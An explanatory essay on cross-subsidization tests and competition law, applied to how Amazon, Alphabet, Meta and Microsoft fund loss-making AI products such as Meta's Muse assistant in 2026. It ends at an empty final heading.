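# Cross-subsidization and Big Tech's capacity to fund loss-making AI

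## What cross-subsidization is and how economists test for it

Cross-subsidization means covering the losses of one line of business with the profits of another. The idea comes from regulating postal, telephone and power companies, which sell several services over one network and often hold a legal monopoly over some of them. It has entered the debate about artificial intelligence because Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon pay for AI development, and for cheap or free AI products, partly from profits in advertising, software, retail and cloud computing. When a company has a very profitable product and also sells AI at a loss, economists need a way to tell whether the profits from one are covering the losses on the other.

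The Australian competition regulator ACCC's *Principles for the public disclosure of record-keeping rule information* (2006) defines a cross-subsidy in the everyday sense, as supplying one group of services at a loss and making up that loss with profits from another group. But a firm with several products has costs that those products share, so whether any one product shows a loss depends on how much of the shared costs the accountants assign to it. Economists therefore use a narrower definition, in which a cross-subsidy is a transfer within a firm that uses one product's profits to cover costs that another product causes but does not earn back.

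### Faulhaber's two tests

The economist Gerald Faulhaber made this definition exact in a 1975 article on pricing in public enterprises. In *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, Faulhaber (2005) noted that the article had become a standard citation for regulators and scholars, and set out to correct the most common errors in applying it.

Economists test for cross-subsidization using two measures of cost. The incremental cost of a product is the cost the firm would avoid if it stopped making that product and kept all the others. The stand-alone cost is the cost of making the product in a firm that makes nothing else. A product receives a subsidy if its revenue is below its incremental cost, and it pays a subsidy if its revenue is above its stand-alone cost. The ACCC therefore uses the stand-alone test to find the source of a subsidy and the incremental test to find the recipient.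 FTI Consulting's *Testing for Cross-Subsidisation* (2016), a report for the British postal company Royal Mail, explains the reasoning behind these limits. Customers whose payments stay between them pay no more than they would for a network of their own, and they make nobody else worse off.

Suppose a hypothetical firm runs a search engine and a chatbot. Search alone would cost 60 and the chatbot alone 50, but both together cost 90 because they share data centers. The chatbot's incremental cost is what the firm would save by closing it, which is 90 − 60 = 30. The incremental cost of search is likewise 90 − 50 = 40.

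Suppose the firm just breaks even, as a regulator might require of a utility. If the chatbot brings in 20, search has to bring in the other 70. That is 10 more than search would cost by itself, and the chatbot's revenue is 10 less than what it adds to the firm's costs. Search customers therefore pay a subsidy of 10 and would be better off without the chatbot. If instead the chatbot brings in 35 and search 55, there is no subsidy in either direction. Search customers gain from the chatbot, because its revenue covers 5 of the cost they would otherwise pay.

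Jamison's *Cost Concepts for Utility Regulators* (2006) shows with an example why incremental cost is a sensible floor for a product's revenue. A firm's second product adds $250,000 to its costs. If the firm has to earn at least that much from the product, a rival that can make it for $200,000 can survive, and this rival lowers the total cost of serving the market. A rival that needs $300,000 would raise the total cost, and the floor does not protect it.

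### Shared costs

The invented firm spends 90 in total, with 40 going to search alone, 30 to the chatbot alone, and 20 to shared data-center capacity that it would save only by closing both products. No fact about the firm determines how to divide that 20 between the products, so accountants can report different results for the chatbot even though customers, prices and cash are the same. An accountant who splits the whole 90 equally charges 45 to each product and reports that the chatbot, with its revenue of 35, loses 10. Another, who splits only the shared 20 equally, reports a loss of 5. A third charges the shared 20 to search and reports a chatbot profit of 5.

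Jamison concludes that such full allocation of costs is arbitrary and largely unusable for economic questions, though it seems fair to some of the people affected. FTI Consulting reaches the same conclusion in a report for Royal Mail, which had an interest in the question. Britain's communications regulator suspected that Royal Mail might use letter revenue to fund parcels, and a firm can meet an incremental-cost standard more easily than a fully allocated one. Royal Mail's interest does not affect the arithmetic above.

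In practice, an investigator has to work out which costs a company would avoid if it dropped the product. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 March 2001* (2001) did this for Deutsche Post, after the parcel carrier UPS complained that the company was using its letter monopoly to sell parcel services below cost. The Commission examined each stage of the mail-order parcel business and found that, without it, Deutsche Post would save all the cost of collecting parcels from mail-order firms and about half the cost of regional and local transport. It would not save the capital cost of its 33 freight centers, because the law obliged it to keep serving people who brought parcels to a post office counter. By this measure, revenue from mail-order parcels had covered their incremental cost since 1996.

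### A firm that is free to make a profit

Faulhaber's result holds for a monopoly that has to break even, as FTI Consulting point out. Google and Microsoft are under no such constraint, and without it the two tests come apart. For a firm with two products, simple algebra gives the relation between them:

search revenue − stand-alone cost of search = total profit + (incremental cost of chatbot − chatbot revenue)

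When total profit is zero, any excess on search equals the chatbot's shortfall, so the two tests agree. If search revenue is instead 120 and chatbot revenue is 35, the firm makes a profit of 65, and search revenue is 60 above its stand-alone cost. The chatbot receives no subsidy, because its revenue more than covers the 30 it adds to costs. The excess on search is monopoly profit. If the chatbot's revenue falls to 20, search revenue is still 60 above its stand-alone cost, but the chatbot now receives a subsidy of 10.

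The stand-alone test therefore gives the same result whether or not there is a subsidy. *Subsidy-Free Pricing*, an entry in the Regulation Body of Knowledge, a reference work for regulators, states that high payments by some customers imply a subsidy to others only if the supplier earns no more than normal profits. For a highly profitable firm, only the incremental-cost test is informative. Illinois uses that test alone as a legal rule. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Section 791.90 Subsidy Tests*, a service counts as unsubsidized if its revenue covers at least its long-run incremental cost, whatever the firm earns elsewhere.

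Who bears the cost also depends on whether the firm is free to make a profit. In the break-even utility, search customers cover the chatbot's loss of 10 through higher prices. A profit-seeking firm already sets search prices to earn the most it can, so closing the chatbot would not lead it to lower them, as long as demand for search does not depend on the chatbot. Its owners bear the loss, since their profit is 50 with the chatbot and would be 60 without it.

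Economists can't tell from a loss in one product which other product covers it. According to Post & Parcel's *Assessing cross-subsidy in Australia Post 2005-06*, the ACCC found that Australia Post's logistics business had received a subsidy, but the money appeared to come from other services open to competition, not from the letter monopoly that had worried its rivals.

### Practices that resemble cross-subsidy

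Many products lose money early because the firm is investing ahead of revenue. Suppose the chatbot adds 30 to costs in each of three years and brings in 20, then 30, then 45. It fails the incremental-cost test in the first year but passes over all three, even after discounting. At 10 percent a year, the third-year surplus of 15 is worth about 12 in the first year, more than the initial shortfall of 10. The multi-year result depends on a forecast, which outsiders can seldom check. If the firm keeps the product going after it no longer expects revenue to cover the added costs, it is subsidizing the product rather than investing in it.

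A loss leader is a product that a firm sells below cost because its buyers also buy other things from the firm. Chen and Rey (2018), in *Competitive Cross-Subsidization*, give the example of Amazon's Kindle Fire tablet, which sold for $199 when the hardware alone cost an estimated $201.70, while Amazon made its profit on e-books. In their model, competing firms cross-subsidize, which contradicts Faulhaber's claim that "under competitive conditions, the issue of cross-subsidy simply does not arise". Shoppers who buy everything from one firm force the price of the whole basket down to cost, but those who pick the best product from each firm will still pay a margin on it. Each firm therefore raises the price of its strong product and cuts the price of its weak one below cost, even without any plan to drive rivals out. Whether a loss leader needs a subsidy in the strict sense depends on whether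 one credits it with the extra profit it brings to other products, which Chen (2026), in *Ecosystem Competition and Cross-Market Subsidization*, calls its spillover value.

In a two-sided market, a company can charge one group nothing without making a loss. People use a search engine for free while advertisers pay to reach them, and neither group is worth serving without the other. The test should therefore cover the whole service, comparing advertising revenue with the cost of answering queries. The same applies to a free chatbot that carries advertisements, but not to one without them, unless subscriptions or some other source of income cover the cost.

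Predatory pricing is pricing below cost to drive out or discipline rivals, and it has its own legal test. It does not require a cross-subsidy, because a firm could finance it from spare cash or debt, as the group of European postal regulators notes (ERGP, 2019). A cross-subsidy can also occur without predation. When a post office charges the same for a letter to a remote village as for one across town, city customers help pay for rural delivery, which many governments want.

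### What AI costs, and over what period

AI products have both fixed costs and per-use costs. Research and training (building a model from data) require large sums before the product has any customers, but these costs do not grow when more people use the finished model. Inference, running the trained model to answer requests, costs something every time. A chatbot's marginal cost, the cost of one more query, consists mostly of inference. Its incremental cost also includes any fixed spending the firm undertakes for that product alone. A chatbot can therefore earn more than its marginal cost on every query and still fail to cover its incremental cost.

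How much of this spending a firm can avoid depends on the time span. Suppose the chatbot has revenue of 20 a year and an incremental cost of 30: 12 for inference power and upkeep, 6 for chips and buildings that only the chatbot uses, and 12 for training new models.

| What closing the chatbot would save | Incremental cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over a few months: power and upkeep | 12 | Covered, with 8 to spare |
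| Over several years: also the replacement of chips and buildings | 18 | Covered, with 2 to spare |
| Over several years, if the firm trains models only for the chatbot: also training | 30 | Subsidy of 10 |

ERGP and FTI Consulting both favor the long-run measure where the cost of expanding capacity matters, as it very much does for companies building data centers to meet demand for AI. The short-run figure can also mislead if it omits what the firm gives up by using an asset one way rather than another, which Jamison counts as a cost. If the firm could rent the chatbot's chips to cloud customers for 15 after paying for power, the chatbot costs it 27 a year from the first day, and revenue of 20 no longer covers that cost.

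Training also complicates the tests, because one model often serves several products. A firm that closed its chatbot would still train the model for its coding assistant, so training is not an incremental cost of the chatbot. By the same argument, it is not an incremental cost of the coding assistant either, so the largest item in the budget seems to be left out of both products' tests. Faulhaber therefore applies the tests to every group of products as well as to each product. Jamison illustrates this with a company that supplies water to four neighborhoods. Each neighborhood has to pay at least $680 to cover its own incremental cost, but two adjacent ones together have to pay at least $1,550, because the company would save that much by dropping both. If each pays $700, every neighborhood covers its own incremental cost, but two adjacent ones together pay only $1,400 and fail the test as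 a group.

The same can happen with AI. Suppose the chatbot earns 20, the coding assistant earns 22, each adds 18 in costs other than training, and the model they share costs 12 to train. Each product covers its own incremental cost, but together they earn 42 and cost 48, so the firm's other businesses have to supply the remaining 6. For a company that trains its own models, testing all its AI products together, with training costs included, is therefore more revealing than testing each one separately.

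Spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips is capital expenditure, which firms charge against profit over several years as depreciation. A firm that buys chips for 60 and expects to use them for six years pays the 60 at once but deducts only 10 a year from profit. The assumed lifetime can determine whether a product appears to need a subsidy. In the middle row of the table, chips and buildings cost the chatbot 6 a year. If they last half as long as the firm assumes, they cost 12 a year, the chatbot's incremental cost rises from 18 to 24, and a product that seemed to cover that cost needs a subsidy of 4. Depreciation also leaves out the return that investors expect on the money invested in the assets, which Jamison counts as a cost.

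Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, shows the strain sooner. If the firm that bought chips for 60 takes in 50 from operations that year, it can report a profit of 40 before interest and tax, but its free cash flow is −10. It then has to cover the missing 10 by drawing on savings, borrowing or issuing shares.

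## How the four companies pay for AI, and why they sell some of it cheaply

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together made about $128 billion in operating profit, which is profit before interest and tax. They spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure that quarter, mostly for data centers and the chips inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totals the companies' capital expenditure plans for all of 2026 at $720–740 billion. Their combined free cash flow over twelve months was $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier.

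| Third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars | Operating profit | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Planned capital expenditure, all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 28.1 | 78.7 | Negative (−42.4 over twelve months) | 220 |
| Alphabet | 40.6 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 13.0 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 45.9 | 45.2 | Positive | 170 |

### Where the money comes from

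Amazon's main source of profit is now its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS made $17.8 billion of the quarter's operating profit, and the North American and international retail segments made $10.3 billion. The retail segments also include most of Amazon's advertising, which brought in $19.6 billion in revenue according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Amazon does not publish its profit on advertising. If that profit is more than about half of advertising revenue, the rest of the retail business loses money.

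Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in cash over the twelve months to September, 29 percent more than a year before, but the company spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) points out that Amazon's capital budget pays for robots and satellites as well as AI. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion spent in the third quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company can fund its plan and will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

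Alphabet still earns most of its profit from advertising. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google Cloud made $11.1 billion of the company's $40.6 billion operating profit. Most of the rest came from Google Services, the segment that contains search and YouTube. Capital expenditure more than doubled in a year, and free cash flow fell to −$9.1 billion. A European Commission fine contributed to the shortfall, as did spending on inventory for the systems that Alphabet builds around its own AI chips and sells to customers. The fine is a one-off, and Alphabet should recover the inventory cost as it sells the systems. But free cash flow had already been −$5.9 billion in the second quarter (Gerut, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026).

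In June Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. By the end of September it had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of other obligations, mainly leases that had not yet begun. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some of these commitments run past 2031.

Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising, $63.1 billion out of $64.6 billion. Meta (2026) reported that operating profit fell 37 percent to $13.0 billion, but that figure includes the cost of a $9.9 billion legal settlement with US states. Without the settlement, operating profit would have risen 11 percent. The settlement may also explain why free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion, since paying just over a fifth of it within the quarter would account for the shortfall.

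At the end of September, Meta had $82.4 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion of debt, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a translated record of its earnings call. Meta also uses other investors' money without borrowing directly. It owns 20 percent of two data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Its partners own the rest, and Meta will pay rent once the buildings are ready.

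Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow in the quarter. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects it to stay positive through the fiscal year ending in June 2027. The company also returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in dividends and share purchases. But late deliveries from suppliers helped keep capital expenditure down to $45.2 billion, and Hood expects it to exceed $50 billion in the next quarter.

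Amazon, Alphabet and Meta no longer bring in enough cash from current business to cover their spending. They make up the difference with savings from past profits and with money from lenders and shareholders, who provide it largely because they trust the established businesses to keep earning. A data center uses up cash during construction even if it later earns back its full cost, so the shortfall alone does not show a cross-subsidy. Whether AI needs a subsidy depends on what each product earns and costs.

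### Which AI loses money

The AI that the companies sell through their cloud businesses seems to pay for itself. In the third quarter, AWS had an operating margin of about 39%, and Google Cloud had one of 36%. Some AI services could still be losing money, because both segments also sell ordinary storage and computing, and Google Cloud includes office software. Google Cloud's margin also excludes the cost of developing Alphabet's general AI models, which Alphabet has recorded since 2023 under "Alphabet-level activities", outside both Google Cloud and Google Services.

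Current margins also look better because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Alphabet said that about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. If nearly all of the $51.4 billion was for technical infrastructure, Alphabet bought about $33 billion of this equipment, but that adds only $1.4 billion to the costs of each later quarter. Two years of buying at that rate would add about $11 billion a quarter, as much as Google Cloud's entire operating profit today. Current margins are therefore a poor guide to whether the equipment now being installed will earn back its cost. Google Cloud could remain profitable, since revenue would grow too and some of the equipment serves search and research.

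Outsiders know less about Microsoft. In October 2026 it began reporting two segments instead of three, and its *FY27 Q1* press release puts the Azure cloud business and Microsoft 365 office software together in a segment called Agents and Infra. Microsoft also published Azure's revenue in dollars for the first time, $33.2 billion, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), but the combined segment does not show the profit on Azure, let alone on the AI within it.

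AI that improves advertising has no price of its own, so the incremental-cost test would have to compare its cost with the advertising revenue that would disappear without it. Meta's advertising revenue was about $13 billion higher than a year earlier, as the company showed 10 percent more ads and charged 14 percent more for each. Meta attributed the higher prices partly to better ad performance, for which it uses AI, and partly to a better economy. It also said that one change to Instagram's recommendations had increased the time people spent watching its short videos by more than 4 percent. This use of AI probably covers its cost, since small improvements apply to a very large business, but the published accounts do not include enough detail to check.

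The free assistants are the most likely to fail the test. Google's Gemini app has 1 billion users, and each request costs money to answer. Subscriptions cover some of the cost, but none of the four companies publishes a separate profit or loss for its assistant. The Gemini app could lose several billion dollars a year without making Alphabet's Google Services segment unprofitable.

Research on frontier models, the most capable ones, brings in no money until a product uses the results. *Meta Platforms (META) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (Who Reports Today, 2026) reports that Meta spent $20.1 billion on research and development in the quarter, a sum that also covers its apps and smart glasses. A company's AI products as a group might cover their costs, including training, if advertising gains are counted, and fall short if they are not. The companies publish neither result.

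### Meta's Muse assistant

Meta's Muse is the clearest case of a company selling a product below cost. It is an AI agent, an assistant that can carry out tasks such as shopping and booking travel, and most people use it free. Meta launched it in the United States and Canada about six weeks before its October earnings call. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that "in the near term, Muse is very compute-intensive to run", and that strong cash flow from the core business, advertising, allows Meta to expand Muse before it makes money.

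More than 10 million people had set up Muse by the time of the call, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day. Meta plans to charge merchants a commission on purchases made through Muse. Early users' orders averaged more than $200. Meta also plans to sell subscriptions to businesses and to people who need the best models or a lot of computing. Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026).

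Meta's case for eventual profit depends on cheaper computing as well as new revenue. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. For example, if a user costs $20 a month to serve and brings in $5, Muse loses $15 a month on that user. A tenfold improvement would cut the cost to $2 and produce a $3 profit without a price increase. But if users respond to a faster and better agent by giving it five times as much work, the cost would rise to $10 and Muse would lose $5 a month on each user, unless revenue rises with use.

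Muse therefore almost certainly fails the incremental-cost test for 2026 but may pass it over five years. The loss is an investment only as long as Meta can reasonably expect to earn it back. Early usage figures are encouraging for Meta, but they cover only six weeks in two wealthy countries. Meta wants to serve billions of people, many of whom buy much less online.

### Why selling below cost can pay

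Muse may also earn money for Meta in a way that would not appear in its own revenue. Users can let Meta use what Muse learns to personalize their content and advertising in its other apps. Let *p* be the price of serving one user, *c* the marginal cost and *v* the spillover value, meaning the profit that the user adds or preserves in the firm's other products. Serving that user pays when

*p* + *v* > *c*

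If a free answer costs the firm $2 and has a spillover value of $3, the firm gains $1. A rival with the same costs and no other business has to charge at least $2. The firm gains from every free answer straight away, so it does not need to drive the rival out or raise its price later.

The spillover has to be profit that the firm would otherwise miss. If someone would have spent the same hour on Instagram without Muse, Meta cannot credit Muse with the advertising shown in that hour.

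Even when a firm makes money by giving a product away, it may earn more by charging for it. The firm in the example makes $100 million before fixed costs with 100 million users and a free product. At a price of $2 it gains $3 per user, so it makes $120 million if 40 million users stay, but only $60 million if 20 million do. A free assistant therefore makes most sense when users are very sensitive to price and each one is worth a lot to the firm's other businesses.

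Google has a defensive reason of this kind. Growth in its search revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 12 percent in the third, and some investors fear that AI assistants are taking over searches that used to carry advertising. If people are going to use an assistant anyway, Google may prefer that they use Gemini, where it might keep some of the advertising profit. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says instead that AI is making people search more. Either way, part of the return on Gemini would appear in the search business's accounts.

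Amazon describes a similar effect in its cloud business. Jassy said that customers who spend more on AI also buy more computing, storage and networking from AWS. That could make it worthwhile to sell AI services at a low margin, although customers might well be spending more on both because they are growing.

### Chen's theory of permanent subsidies

Chen turns this idea into a theory of competition between a firm with one business and an entrant with several. Chen's example is food delivery in China, where Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me had about 95 percent of the market. When the retailer JD.com entered in early 2025, the three companies spent an estimated 100 billion yuan on subsidies in six months, and none of them left the market or raised prices. Chen argues that this happened because a person who orders lunch may later borrow from the same company, and Alibaba can use order data to judge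 who is creditworthy. The companies can therefore subsidize meals indefinitely without raising prices to recover the money.

This plausibly explains why the companies fought so hard for customers, but six months of losses are not enough evidence that the subsidies are permanent. Chen also reports that market leaders typically earn margins of 10 to 15 percent on delivery, whereas under the central theorem both firms would lose money on it.

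The mathematics has more serious problems. Leaving out random shocks, the model's equation for demand is

incumbent's next market share = current share + γ × [(entrant's subsidy − incumbent's subsidy) − κ × (incumbent's price − entrant's price)]

where γ and κ are positive numbers that describe how strongly customers respond. If prices are equal and the entrant offers the larger subsidy, the incumbent's share goes up. An entrant that handed out vouchers would lose customers to its rival, so the sign of the subsidies is the wrong way round.

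Chen's rule for the entrant's best subsidy would still be wrong if the sign were corrected. The rule adds the spillover value of one more customer today to the value of a larger market share tomorrow. But in the model, today's subsidy changes only tomorrow's market share. Today's spillover value is the same whatever subsidy the entrant chooses, so it is not a reason to choose a larger one. The theorems about permanent losses use this rule and are therefore unreliable. The condition *p* + *v* > *c* does not depend on those theorems, but it does not show that subsidies will last forever or that every firm will offer them.

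### What low prices can and cannot show

The spillover condition explains why a company might sell AI below cost, but finding out whether it does requires knowing its costs as well as its prices. Meta sells developers access to its Muse models, competing with OpenAI and Anthropic. If it charges less than they do, it may be using advertising profits, but it may also have a smaller model, more efficient chips or a less capable product. Zuckerberg described this as a high-margin business that would help pay for training. If he is right, its revenue more than covers the cost of inference, and Meta's motive for selling to developers differs from its motive for giving Muse away.

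Falling costs make price cuts harder to interpret, including those that AI companies made in the summer of 2026. A price cut points to a subsidy only if the new price is below cost. Suppose a company charges $2.50 for work that costs $2 in computing. If a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the cost to $0.20, the company can cut its price by 80 percent, to $0.50, and still earn a higher percentage margin than before.

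When a company adds AI to its office software, customers pay one price for the whole package, so outsiders can't tell from that price whether the AI covers its own cost. In January 2025 Google included Gemini in its Workspace business plans, where it had previously been an extra costing $20 or more a month. Google raised the price of the Business Standard plan from $12 to $14 per user per month. If the average user's AI requests cost Google less than $2 a month, the increase covers them. If they cost $3, Google has to find the other dollar elsewhere, perhaps from customers who would otherwise have moved to Microsoft.

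Microsoft, by contrast, is extending charges that rise with use to some business customers of its Copilot assistant, which had 30 million paid seats by the middle of 2026. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft will switch on usage-based billing by default for eligible services under its Copilot Business licenses. Charging for each task can cover the computing used by people who run an agent all day, who can make a flat subscription unprofitable. The change suggests that Microsoft does not intend to pay for unlimited business use out of its other profits.

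It is hard to tell from a free offer where the money behind it comes from, as three offers in India show. In October 2025 Google and the telecom company Reliance Jio announced 18 months of Google's AI Pro plan at no charge for eligible Jio customers. Google can fund such an offer from its large advertising profits. But Perplexity, an AI search company with no comparable business, had given customers of the telecom company Airtel a free year of its Pro plan that July, and in November OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go. Both rely on money from investors. All three offers could be ordinary attempts to win customers who will pay later. Google, however, can also benefit from a user who never subscribes but keeps using its search engine, while OpenAI and Perplexity have to earn their return mainly from the assistant itself.

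## When competition law forbids pricing funded by other profits

Neither American nor European competition law forbids a company from covering the losses of one business with the profits of another. Meta, for example, is allowed to spend its advertising profits on a free assistant. But how a company uses the money can break the law. For AI, the practices that matter most are predatory pricing and tying (supplying one product only together with another).

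### The American test

The leading American case on predatory pricing concerned cigarettes. In 1980 Liggett, which was close to going out of business, began selling plain-packaged generic cigarettes for about 30 percent less than branded ones. Brown & Williamson, which was losing branded customers to them, launched its own generics in 1984 and offered wholesalers larger rebates than Liggett did. Liggett sued, alleging that Brown & Williamson was selling generics at a loss to make Liggett raise its prices, so that smokers would have less reason to give up the profitable brands.

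The US Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993) set the test that still applies. A plaintiff must prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of the defendant's cost. The plaintiff must also prove a dangerous probability of recoupment, meaning that the defendant would earn back its losses through higher prices later. (That is the standard under the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies. Liggett sued under a law on price discrimination in goods, which requires only a reasonable prospect.)

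The Court accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had priced below cost for 18 months and intended to harm competition. Liggett still lost, because there was no evidence that Brown & Williamson could have pushed generic prices above the competitive level. Sales of generics had risen from 2.8 billion cigarettes in 1981 to 80 billion in 1989.

Recoupment has to cover interest as well as the losses. Suppose a company loses $1 billion a year for two years, and its investors expect a return of 10 percent a year. By the end of the second year it has to recoup $2.1 billion including interest, which would take about $840 million of extra profit in each of the next three years. Recoupment is harder for a company with a small market share, because its competitors also benefit from higher prices. Brown & Williamson had 11 to 12 percent of the cigarette market, so the Court estimated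 that the industry had to earn about $9 extra for every $1 the company lost. If a company had 90 percent of its market, the industry would have to earn only about $1.11 extra for every $1 lost.

The Court did not decide which measure of cost is appropriate. Both sides had agreed on average variable cost, which the legal scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed in 1975. Areeda and Turner argued that courts should allow any price above marginal cost, but that a firm has no legitimate reason to charge less, since it would lose money on each extra sale. Marginal cost seldom appears in company accounts, so they suggested average variable cost as a substitute. Their rule would therefore allow a chatbot to be priced high enough to cover inference but not the training of its model.

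### Whether predation is rational

The recoupment requirement rests on the reasoning in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), a dispute about cross-subsidy. American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for two decades to sell cheaply in the United States, using high profits in Japan to fund the scheme. The Supreme Court found this implausible because a predator's losses are certain and immediate, while its reward depends on driving rivals out and then keeping prices high without attracting new ones. Profits in Japan could cover losses in America, but they gave the companies no reason to incur them. By the same reasoning, large advertising profits at Google and Meta do not by themselves make a cheap AI product suspicious.

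Supporters of the strict test point out that predators and honest competitors both cut prices. If courts often mistake one for the other, companies will become afraid to compete. When a predator fails to raise its prices later, buyers have had a bargain, which is why the US Supreme Court said that "unsuccessful predation is in general a boon to consumers". A mistaken judgment against a free AI assistant could make hundreds of millions of people pay for something that a company was willing to give them.

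This argument is persuasive when the company can profit only by raising prices later. It is weaker when the company also gains elsewhere. If a free assistant adds enough value to the company's other businesses, the company profits from the start. A rival with no other business may have to leave the market even if the price never rises. Users would then lose choice, and perhaps faster improvement, but a test based on later prices would miss that harm. Few plaintiffs have brought predatory pricing claims since 1993, perhaps because predation is rare or because the test is too hard to meet.

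Spillover also gives the defendant an innocent explanation, however. It makes pricing below cost more plausible without making it more harmful.

American law leaves unclear whether recoupment in a different market counts. In *Brooke Group* the Supreme Court wrote of harm to competition in "the relevant market", which suggests that prices have to rise in the same market where the defendant cut them. But Liggett, the plaintiff, argued that the defendant would recoup its losses on generic cigarettes through higher profits on branded ones, and the Court accepted that such a theory could succeed in principle. Because the jury had treated all cigarettes as one market, the case did not settle the question.

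The economic argument for counting profits from other markets is simple, because overpaying harms advertisers as much as it harms chatbot users. But a company with many products nearly always gains something elsewhere from a low price, so almost any low price could look predatory. Courts could instead count only profits that come from weaker competition. If a free assistant adds $3 of advertising profit because people like using it, that profit would not count, since the company can earn it without harming rivals. The $3 would count if the company keeps it because rival assistants disappear before they can take business from its search engine.

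### The European test

In the EU, only a dominant company can commit this offense, meaning one with enough market power to act largely independently of its rivals and customers. The Court of Justice set the price limits in *AKZO* (1991). AKZO, a Dutch chemicals group, sold organic peroxides to plastics makers and flour mills. When ECS, a small British firm that sold mainly to mills, began approaching plastics customers, AKZO threatened it and cut prices to the mills. Like Brown & Williamson, AKZO accepted losses in one line of business to protect profits in another.

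Under *AKZO*, a dominant company's price is predatory if it is below average variable cost, because the company loses money on every sale and the Court presumes that its only purpose is to eliminate competitors. A price between average variable cost and average total cost is predatory if it is part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition. A price above average total cost is not predatory.

The Commission does not have to prove recoupment. The Court decided this in *Tetra Pak II* (1996), a case about a company that had a near-monopoly in cartons for long-life drinks and sold other cartons below cost in Italy. It confirmed the rule in *France Télécom* (2009), a case about a subsidiary that sold broadband below cost while the French market was growing fast. The Court wanted the Commission to be able to act before rivals had left. A drawback is that the rule can condemn low prices even when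 buyers would never have faced higher prices later to recover the losses.

In its 2001 Deutsche Post decision, the Commission used the incremental-cost test to identify predatory pricing. Deutsche Post's revenue from mail-order parcels had been below the incremental cost of that service from 1990 to 1995, but the Commission imposed no fine for this because the proper cost measure had been unclear at the time.

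The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, bring these rulings together. They suggest two practical measures of cost:

- **Average avoidable cost** covers what the company would have saved by not producing the output in question. It usually stands in for average variable cost, but it also includes any capacity that the company added for the low-price sales.
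- **Long-run average incremental cost** also includes fixed and sunk costs specific to the product, such as its development, and the cost of capital. It stands in for average total cost but leaves out costs that the company would have without the product.

The second measure matters in research-heavy industries. The Commission used it against the chipmaker Qualcomm, and the EU's General Court upheld that choice in 2024. By the same reasoning, the cost of training a model would count if the company trained it specifically for the assistant, but not if the company would have trained it anyway. The guidelines also allow the Commission to include profit that the company gives up, such as the rent it could have earned from the chips that the assistant uses.

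The Commission compares prices with costs, whatever the source of the money, and the guidelines contain no separate rule on cross-subsidy. But the Commission can act against predatory pricing in a market the company does not dominate if that market is closely linked to one it dominates. In *AKZO* and *Tetra Pak II*, the signs of such a link included shared customers and competitors. The company's strength in the dominated market must also give it a favored position in the other.

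White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) compares the final guidelines with the 2024 draft. Under the draft, the Commission would presume that predatory pricing and some forms of tying exclude rivals unless the company proved otherwise. Under the final version, which has applied since 10 October 2026, how much evidence the Commission needs depends on how harmful the practice generally is. The Commission also restored a rough guide that a company with less than 40 percent of a market is unlikely to be dominant.

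The change affects predatory pricing cases less than it seems to. Once the Commission shows that a dominant company's price fails the cost test, it still does not have to prove separately that the price harmed competition. EU courts have never accepted a dominant company's claim that its predatory prices did not harm competition.

### Reliance Jio's free phone service

An Indian case shows how much depends on whether a company is dominant. Reliance Jio, a subsidiary of the oil and petrochemicals group Reliance Industries, launched its mobile network in September 2016 with free calls and data. Bhatia and Palepu, in *Reliance Jio*, put the incumbents' combined market share at almost three-fourths. One of them, Airtel, complained to the Competition Commission of India, which dismissed the case in June 2017. The commission found that Jio, with less than 7 percent of the market, was not dominant,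 and it did not regard heavy investment by a rich parent as an abuse. In 2018 the telecom regulator amended its own rule on predatory pricing, a change that Wolters Kluwer's *Penetrative Pricing* describes as allowing Jio to carry on.

The ruling makes sense for an entrant, since a company with 7 percent of customers cannot raise prices at will, and a ban on free offers would have protected the incumbents. But Jio now has more than 500 million users, according to Khaleej Times, and has raised its prices several times. The free period ended long before anyone could have called Jio dominant. Because the law applies only to dominant companies, it does not cover pricing that helps a company become dominant.

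Google and Meta, like Jio, used money from other businesses to enter a new market. But the oil business that funded Jio gave it no special access to phone users, whereas Google's search engine and Meta's apps already reach the people who might use an AI assistant. The European rule on linked markets could therefore apply to Google and Meta even where the Indian reasoning would not.

### The tests applied to a free assistant

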